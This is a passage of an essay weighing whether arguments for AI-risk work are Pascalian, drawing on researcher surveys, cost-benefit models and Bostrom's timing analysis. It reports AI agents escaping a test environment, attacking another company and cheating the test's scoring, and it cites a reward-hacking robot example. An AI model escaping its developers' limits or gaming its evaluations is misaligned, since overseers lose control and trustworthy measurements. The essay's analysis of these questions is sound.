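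Several current and former researchers at the large AI companies have since given high figures in public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* noted that Palisade had found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams were overrepresented. These statements show that the people making the case don't think the danger is remote, but learning what AI researchers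 in general believe requires a sample that doesn't depend on who is worried enough to speak.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research organisation AI Impacts has run some of the largest such surveys. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied. It gave each respondent one of three questions at random. The general question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the third was the general question limited to the next 100 years.

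The median answer to the general question was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

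AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The fullest press account is Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Replies | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%) |
| Median answer to the general question | 5% | 10% |
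| Mean answer to the general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |

AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean, which is the figure an expected value calculation uses, rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents move up. Both surveys predate the recent warnings from inside the AI companies. Researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

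### Who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey did not take part. If they had stayed away because they thought the danger was nonsense, the survey would greatly exaggerate their profession's concern. In the worst case, all of them would have answered zero, and the true median would be zero.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this happened. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people who declined could not have known that the survey asked about it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which suggests that few quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. AI Impacts also paid respondents, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

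The best evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Some couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject, and others had discussed it only a few times. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, yet their median estimate was also 5%.

An audience with strong feelings about the subject gives very different answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to differences in the question and the date. If many campaigners had answered the AI Impacts survey, its results would probably be closer to those of the Harvard audience.

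The answer to one criticism of the 5% figure raises another. If researchers who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure can't owe much to careful study. Those who had thought about the topic a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, so more thought does not seem to reduce the worry. But a machine learning researcher who has never considered how an AI system could take control may be no better at estimating the risk than an educated outsider. AI Impacts itself warns against treating the figures as reliable forecasts, but says they are useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

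### What the question asked

In 2023, one of the two narrower questions had a median answer of 10%, twice that of the general question. But the narrower questions cover only some AI catastrophes, those that happen within 100 years or those that result from a loss of control, so neither kind can be more likely than AI catastrophes as a whole. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows that the answers only loosely reflect considered probabilities.

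The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, which supporters of AI safety sometimes forget. Aaron Scher of MIRI described the survey's median as something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). AI Impacts can't tell how much of the probability is for extinction alone. Respondents who explained their answers often mentioned other outcomes, which is some evidence that the share is low. The distinction hardly affects Bostrom's argument, in which permanently losing humanity's potential is about as bad as extinction, but it matters a good deal for estimating how many people would die.

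Another worry is that people who think a risk is negligible may write 1% or 5% because they don't know how to express a much smaller number. Members of the public apparently did this until the forecasting tournament's organisers asked them for odds. AI Impacts replied that somebody who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too had meant a tiny chance. This is a good reply for the upper half of the answers, but it is less convincing for people who write 5% to mean "unlikely". Only a survey that asked researchers for odds could show how many do that.

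Researchers' answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI language models, which gave a median of 10%. Models learn from human writing, including news about surveys like this one, so their agreement adds little evidence. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors gave 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate, an opinion that is lost when a survey reports only a median.

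Even allowing generously for these problems, many AI researchers think the risk is well above one in a million. If half of the respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least 5%, that is about 1,400 published researchers. Critics can argue that these researchers are mistaken, but not that they consider the risk remote.

### Thornley's coin

In 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of Masrani's critics, argued that a high p(doom) doesn't answer the charge of Pascal's mugging. He imagined that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is almost no chance that he is telling the truth, and you tell him that this looks like a Pascal's mugging. He replies that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to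 hell is 50%. But that doesn't make it any more likely that giving him your wallet would change the outcome.

That reply is no reason to hand over a wallet, because the 50% is the chance of hell, and the stranger hasn't shown that he can change it. Similarly, telling someone that the median researcher puts p(doom) at 10% doesn't address her doubt that her donation or career will affect the outcome. A reader of Brennan's essay who works in AI safety raised the same problem, writing that the risk might be large but that a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

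Thornley didn't think AI safety is a Pascal's mugging either. He believed an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough, because the outcome is still open and most of his readers are within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. That may be true, but we can't get a probability from it, because being four introductions away from a president is very different from being able to change the president's mind.

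One reader objected that Thornley had misunderstood the people who cite p(doom), since they are usually discussing what a government or society should do. Their reply then assumes only that a government could substantially reduce a high risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated, but thought it far too doubtful when applied to individuals. Bengio was writing about public policy, so Thornley's criticism weakens his reply to the wager less than it weakens the same reply when someone uses it to recruit a student.

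### One person among ten thousand

Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower p(doom) from 10% to 9%. If they share the credit equally, each has lowered the risk by 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. That equals Lewis's threshold and is about a sixtieth of the figure in Wiblin's example, but it is ten billion times higher than the chance Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise.

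This result depends on both p(doom) and the share of catastrophes that safety work prevents. If p(doom) were 0.1% and the field still prevented a tenth of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, as in the example, it would lower the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, and each person's share would be one in 100 million. A sceptic who accepts a p(doom) of 10% can reach the same figure by supposing that the field prevents only one catastrophe in a thousand. The surveys of researchers provide evidence about p(doom), but they don't show what share of catastrophes safety work prevents.

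Dividing the reduction in risk equally among everyone working on it also overstates what a newcomer adds if the most useful work gets done first. If the reduction grows with the square root of the number of people, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much, the next person to join adds half the average, or one in two million. For someone choosing a career, the relevant number is how much the risk falls if she joins, which could be more or less than the average depending on her skills.

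People disagree about whether such a chance is Pascalian even when they agree on its size. One forum commenter put the typical individual's contribution at 50 in a million or less and still thought that spending a career on it seemed Pascalian, adding that they would not devote a lifetime to a religion at those odds. Another replied that 50 in a million is one in 20,000, and that nobody objects to a lottery with those odds if the tickets are good value. The first commenter answered that it also matters how much a person gives up. A small chance is acceptable for voting, which takes an hour, but a career is most of what a person has to give.

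Lewis's examples mostly concern easy precautions or jobs that are worth doing for other reasons, so they don't settle this disagreement. A pilot who never has an engine failure has still flown thousands of passengers, whereas a safety researcher whose work doesn't affect the risk may have accomplished less, unless the research is useful in some other way, as Barak recommends. Whether a one-in-a-million chance is worth a career also depends on the stakes, including how much weight to give people alive today.

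### The chance of making things worse

These calculations count only the ways safety work can help. A reader of Thornley's post observed that many people in the field think some of its respected projects have increased the risk, and disagree only about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone who counts the chance of preventing a catastrophe must also count the chance of causing one.

Counting both the work that lowers the risk and the work that raises it can shrink the estimate. Suppose each person's work shifts the risk by one in a million, with 51% of people lowering it and 49% raising it. The average reduction is then 2% (51% minus 49%) of one in a million, or one in 50 million. Together, the 10,000 people would lower p(doom) by 0.02 percentage points instead of one. If the shares were equal, their work would have no net effect, however high p(doom) was.

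Another commenter on Lewis's post proposed that an argument is a Pascal's mugging, and should be ignored, if its reasoning supports doing the opposite equally well. The original mugger's argument meets this criterion because, for all Pascal knows, someone else will reward him even more for keeping his wallet. The commenter thought that the argument for AI safety work would meet it too if advanced AI were extremely unlikely in the next 200 years, because researchers so far from the technology could not tell whether they were making it safer or accidentally speeding it up, and their early mistakes might mislead everyone who came later.

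The test requires exactly equal reasons to expect help and harm, which people rarely have, and a small imbalance is enough to decide an expected value calculation when the stakes are high. But the commenter was right that knowing more about the technology makes it easier to tell whether an action will help or harm. Researchers can now check whether a method makes existing AI systems behave better, which nobody could do in 2015, before those systems existed. They still can't easily check whether publishing the method will help a company build something more dangerous a year sooner. So for an individual, not knowing whether their work will help or harm is a more serious uncertainty than whether p(doom) is 5% or 10%.

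### Numbers without a track record

Sceptics who call the case for AI risk Pascalian may not mean that the probability is small. JWS, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the argument tends to follow the same course. A sceptic calls concern about AI Pascalian, a defender replies that the probabilities are fairly large, the sceptic says that the percentages have no basis, and the defender lists famous scientists who share them. JWS thought that the two were talking about different things. Pascal's wager doesn't require anyone to examine evidence that God exists, because the argument works for any probability above zero. Sceptics often mean that people concerned about AI, like Pascal, ask others to change their lives or their laws because of reasoning that has no clear connection to an empirical track record.

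Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made this complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Citing the median researcher's estimate of 10% would not answer her, because she wants to know how anybody could find out that it was wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the scientists defenders cite most often, has conceded much of this. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he calls a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but says nobody knows how to estimate it.

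JWS advised defenders to offer evidence instead of arguing about which subjective probabilities are large enough to act on. Some evidence now exists for parts of their case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania reported that outside investigators found about 700 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat. Sceptics can examine this documented case of AI systems acting outside their developers' limits without trusting anyone's p(doom), though it does not show how likely extinction is.

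## Does the case for reducing AI risk need the far future?

About 8 billion people are alive today. If one person's career lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, as in the example of the 10,000 safety researchers, it saves an expected 8,000 of them. Saving that many people with bednets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $32 million. On this estimate, the career does a great deal of good even if future generations count for nothing.

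A near-term framing of the case for AI safety, which rests only on harm to people now alive, drops several premises of Greaves and MacAskill's argument. It doesn't assume 10²⁴ future people, conscious software or settlements in space, and it doesn't depend on whether a life that never begins is a loss. It still requires that the risk be large enough to matter and that safety work reduce it on balance. Barak said that a convincing near-term danger would be reason enough to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation for a 1% risk counted only living people.

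The near-term framing also limits the stakes to the roughly 8 billion people now alive, whereas Pascal's mugger can always promise more. Matthews's imagined donation, which lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, was worth 10³⁵ lives when future people counted. Without them, it is worth less than a ten-millionth of one life. However, Buffon's threshold would still rule out a one in a million chance of saving everybody.

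### What a government would pay

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The United States has about 330 million people, so cutting everyone's risk of death by one in a thousand would save an expected 330,000 lives, worth $3.3 trillion at that value.

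Carl Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious version of this calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Shulman has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Thornley is the philosopher who imagined God's coin. They consider events that would kill at least 5 billion people and take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these risks come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

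Shulman and Thornley propose a decade of spending on vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume that all of it arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth $517 billion even if only the benefits to them are counted.

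Most of these assumptions are deliberately unfavourable. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is that the programme would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. But other standard methods give lower values. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000 a year, a threshold that American analysts often apply to medical treatments, the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold out of date and think many parts of the programme would pass even so.

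The weakest input is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment explains what the estimate means but gives little reason to believe it. If the true figure is one in 2,000, the programme costs more than it is worth to Americans under the cautious assumptions.

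AI also accounts for very little of the money. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. The case for the pandemic spending doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters, because COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and pandemics that bad occur about once a century. Preventing a fifth of them would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic projects cost. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, because there has been no AI disaster on that scale.

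By Shulman and Thornley's cautious method, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worth it for living Americans alone if it lowers the risk by about one in 50,000. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that this sum would lower the risk by one in 10,000, five times what is needed. But their estimate covers the risk over a whole century, and most people now alive will die of other causes before it ends, so the real margin is smaller.

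### What longtermism still adds

Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to base policy on longtermism, though they don't reject the view itself. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should make almost any sacrifice to lower existential risk slightly. It might cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists to abandon technologies that are only slightly dangerous, and keep trained people in sealed colonies so that they could rebuild civilisation. Voters would not tolerate this for long. Shulman and Thornley think that policy based on cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use, would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would.

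Their reason is that the best projects pass both tests and each further project achieves less. In one of their examples, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance alone reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, but halving the second after the first reduces it by only another quarter of a point. This is plausible, but they have no data on how quickly the returns to real projects fall.

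The clearest exception is a refuge where a few people could survive a disaster and start again. It would save hardly anyone now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists persuade the public to pay for refuges, and that governments count the public's willingness to pay as a benefit. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. In a survey they cite, 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

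Counting only living people also narrows the gap between AI and nuclear war. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war, because humanity would probably recover from even a terrible war. But if an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people and a full-scale nuclear war killed 5 billion, his figures would imply 800 million expected deaths from AI and 250 million from nuclear war, a ratio of about three to one.

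### Jones's share of GDP

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what a society of entirely selfish people should spend on AI risk. He first noted that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP of about $85,000 per person.

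In Jones's model, a typical person with income *y* chooses how much to spend on safety, *x*, in order to maximise:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

Here *u* is the benefit of consuming what is left after spending on safety, and *δ*(*x*) is the one-off risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life after that, and *β* discounts it for coming later. Spending more on safety reduces consumption now but raises the person's chance of surviving beyond the period.

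In the baseline version, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how these results change when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
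|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

If the initial risk is 0.1%, the best amount to spend is nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied the assumptions together, with initial risks of up to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

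These shares look far too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The formula's first term counts the consumption lost in only one of the ten years, while *V* includes all the remaining years of life.

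If we count all ten years of lost consumption and change nothing else, optimal spending in the baseline case falls to zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. A risk of 5% would justify spending 8.3% of GDP, and a risk of 10% would justify 15.8%. So very large spending is still justified for people who think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, but not for those who think the chance is 1%.

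A small programme could still be worthwhile at a 1% risk, because Jones assumes that money achieves little. In his baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about one in 8 million, some 80 times less than Greaves and MacAskill assume. If their estimate is closer to the truth for the first few billion dollars, Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would be a bargain even though trillions would be a waste. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

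### Faster AI could also save lives

Safety research costs money, and slowing AI down could also lead to deaths if the technology would cure diseases. Bostrom, whose figure of 10⁵² future lives Matthews and Barak objected to, sets future generations aside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die anyway.

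In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. A safe superintelligence would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, a launch raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33%.

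Those limits compare launching immediately with never launching. When safety research can lower the risk, waiting is often better. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom calculates that the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and more than nine years for a starting risk of 50%. If people discount later years of life by 3% a year, the delays grow to 2.6 and 11.3 years. With a starting risk of 5%, the best choice is to launch immediately, with or without this discounting. In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

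In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into military or secret programmes. In the comments on his LessWrong post of the paper, he said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct view, but thought it might be one part of a better view.

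The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in the present circumstances. One LessWrong reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another pointed out that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting only their own years of life leaves this out. Bostrom replied that although concern for children favours waiting, people also care about their ageing parents, which favours speed.

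The reader's complaint about slim chances is a good one, because slim chances can dominate Bostrom's simplest model too. Suppose you think a safe superintelligence has only a 3% chance of giving people 1,400-year lives and will otherwise leave lifespans as they are. A successful launch would then roughly double your remaining life expectancy, to about 81 years, so by Bostrom's rule you should accept a 50% chance that everyone dies immediately. He acknowledges that few people would accept a 50% chance of immediate death for an equal chance of doubling their remaining life. His later models therefore give extra years less weight the longer a life already is, but in the simple model this adjustment would lower the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

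How much risk people should accept depends heavily on such adjustments. Slides by Jones (2025) describe a choice between ordinary growth and AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under one standard assumption about the value of extra consumption, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra consumption matters less to those who are already rich, the limit falls to 2% or less. It rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, since people who want to live longer care little whether they die of cancer or of AI.

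In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that people who care only about their own survival should take bigger gambles than is best for humanity. He worried that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk. A selfish developer who would have waited at a 50% risk might go ahead once better techniques lowered it to 20%.

Bostrom's argument applies much more to delaying AI than to funding safety research that doesn't delay it. If a successful launch would bring 1,400 years of life, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 14 years to each person now alive. If people would live only another 40 years, the same reduction is worth less than five months. So people who are hopeful about AI's medical benefits have a stronger reason to want it to be safe, even if they want it soon.

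### Would a donor still choose AI?

A project can be good value for a government but a poor choice for a donor. Shulman and Thornley's programme would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. This is very cheap for a government that values its citizens' lives at $7 million or more. But a donor who cares equally about people everywhere can save up to 20 times as many lives with the same money by buying bednets, at $4,000 a life.

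AI safety does better than the programme as a whole, but it still saves fewer present lives per dollar than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves an expected 80,000 of the people now alive, at $12,500 a life. Shivani's $10,000 would save 0.8 lives through AI safety and 2.5 through bednets. On the restricted estimate of future people, AI safety was 4,000 times better than bednets, so leaving out future generations reverses the ranking.

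The ranking now depends on whose estimate of p(doom) is right. Suppose $1 billion still averts 1% of catastrophes. AI safety then beats bednets if p(doom) is above about 0.3%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% makes the two roughly equal, while the AI experts' median of 3% makes AI safety about ten times better. But if $1 billion averts only 0.1% of catastrophes, p(doom) has to be above 3%, which the experts' median does not exceed.

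Two further facts favour bednets. Malaria kills mostly young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Bednets also save lives within a few years, whereas an AI catastrophe might not come for decades, by which time fewer of the people alive today would be left to save.

Someone choosing a career can reach a different answer from someone choosing a charity. If her work would lower the risk by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. Saving that many with bednets would cost $32 million, more than most people could ever donate, so she should probably do the work. But if it has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming, the odds used earlier, it would save only an expected 160. Bednets could save as many for $640,000, which a well-paid software engineer could donate over a working life.

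## Did arguments from near-term danger win over machine learning researchers?

Some researchers argued for AI safety without appealing to the far future years before Jones, Shulman and Thornley put a monetary value on the danger to living people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out technical problems for machine learning researchers to solve. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a badly designed machine learning system, and illustrated the idea with an office-cleaning robot.

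If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision. If they reward it only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in the way. They could penalise it for any change to its surroundings, but then it would also try to stop people from changing things. Researchers could already experiment with problems like these in 2016.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned superintelligent agents with badly specified goals only to set them aside. It said that such extreme scenarios could lead to needlessly speculative and imprecise discussion, as some critics had complained, but that the same basic problems would probably matter more as AI became more capable. The comparison with Pascal doesn't apply to this argument, because someone can want a robot that doesn't knock over a vase without believing there is any chance of extinction. However,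 the argument also doesn't show that preventing accidents is more important than work on privacy or fairness, which the paper strongly supported. The paper didn't claim that AI safety should come before other causes, so it avoided the objection Matthews had made to that claim a year earlier.

### Two proposals to drop longtermism

Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, wanted to argue that AI safety should be a top priority without relying on moral philosophy. He had recently joined Anthropic and worked full-time on AI safety, although he was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and gave people alive today much more weight than distant generations. He suggested that effective altruists introduce their ideas to newcomers by claiming that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance.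 His own estimate for AI was 10% to 20%. Each further premise, such as the equal importance of future people, was another claim that a newcomer might reject.

Nanda admitted that both claims sound very weird and that people are right to doubt them at first. He also accepted that his argument asks people to spend a lot on preventing something that might never have happened. He thought people could accept this without committing to maximising expected value, since those who reject that rule still want bridges and planes to fail far less often than once in a thousand times.

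Engineers know how to make a bridge safer, though, and a 1% risk of extinction is a reason to donate only if the donation lowers it. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would save more of the people now alive than spending it on bednets if it removed a hundredth of that risk, but not if it removed only a thousandth.

Two months later, Alexander (2022), in *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”*, made a similar proposal for talking to people who aren't philosophers. He had defended Bostrom's multiplication against Matthews in 2015, but now thought it better to start with the danger to the listener. He cited a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He wrote that if you are under about 50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know. He expected people to then argue about whether the danger was real, which he considered the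 right question, instead of whether anyone can affect the year 30,000.

Alexander also compared a one in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse with the lives that $30 million could save now through the best charities. But he doubted that real donors would face this choice, partly because nobody can reliably calculate chances that small. Matthews had said something similar about the probabilities in 2015. The political journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed that the philosophy was unnecessary, and said so in the subtitle of his essay *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

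MacAskill replied to Alexander that he preferred to promote what he fundamentally believed. He worried that people who joined the cause out of fear for their own generation might later switch sides. If they decided that safe AI would bring them endless bliss and that the risk was small by comparison, they would want to build AI faster. This worry was reasonable, since Bostrom's 2026 calculation counts only people now alive and can justify very large risks. MacAskill also feared that people who had joined because of the near-term danger would lose interest if AI progress slowed.

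He wasn't convinced that the near-term message was more persuasive either. The research group Rethink Priorities had tested messages on educated members of the public, and those about longtermism did about as well as those about existential risk. When people were asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last. But these tests are weak evidence about machine learning researchers, who already know the technology and may have quite different objections.

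### Twenty-two words in 2023

The statement that Richards and colleagues criticised was even simpler than Nanda's two claims. Its 22 words contained no probability, argument or mention of future generations. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to a preamble, the statement was short to help overcome the difficulty people can have in voicing concerns about AI's most severe risks. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope that the statement would help make extinction from AI an acceptable subject for public debate.

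The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. The list showed that worry about extinction extended beyond philosophers. But the signatories might have had different reasons for signing, since a longtermist might care mainly about future people who would never be born, while another signatory might care only about the 8 billion people already here.

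Richards and colleagues brought up Pascal even though arguments from near-term danger leave out future generations. Critics who associate AI risk with longtermism may think they are hearing the longtermist argument even when nobody is making it.

### What conference authors liked to read

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates 2022) reports a small test of how researchers respond to different introductions to AI safety. Gates and Collin Burns asked randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences to read or watch eight pieces. About 28 people rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table lists the pieces from most to least preferred.

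| Author | Subject |
|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | How AI systems change in kind as they grow |
| Vael Gates | What AI researchers say about future AI and its risks |
| Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety concerns |
| John Schulman | Common arguments about alignment |
| Stuart Russell | The danger of giving AI the wrong goals |
| Paul Christiano | Current research on alignment |
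| Ajeya Cotra | Why alignment could be hard with deep learning |
| Joe Carlsmith | Existential risk from AI that seeks power |

Participants generally preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano had all helped write *Concrete Problems*. Participants often complained that the readings were too philosophical or speculative and focused too much on fear or existential risk. They also wanted more empirical evidence.

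The two least popular pieces, by Cotra and Carlsmith, both argue that AI systems themselves could become dangerous, and neither is mainly about future generations. Dropping longtermism would not have been enough for readers who disliked the idea of dangerous AI systems. But none of the eight pieces was written to defend Bostrom's multiplication, so we can't tell from the test how much worse an argument from astronomical numbers would have done.

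The ratings also did not measure persuasion. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. A researcher could enjoy them and carry on as before. One commenter suspected that researchers most liked the arguments for AI safety that left out the main concerns about advanced AI. Others suggested asking participants how much each piece had changed their minds.

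The ranking is also uncertain. Everyone received the pieces in the same order and could see who had written them. Participants probably knew that Gates, who was running the test and had not yet paid them, had given one of the talks. When participants rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4. A reader calculated that a gap at least this large would arise about 29% of the time even if the true averages were equal.

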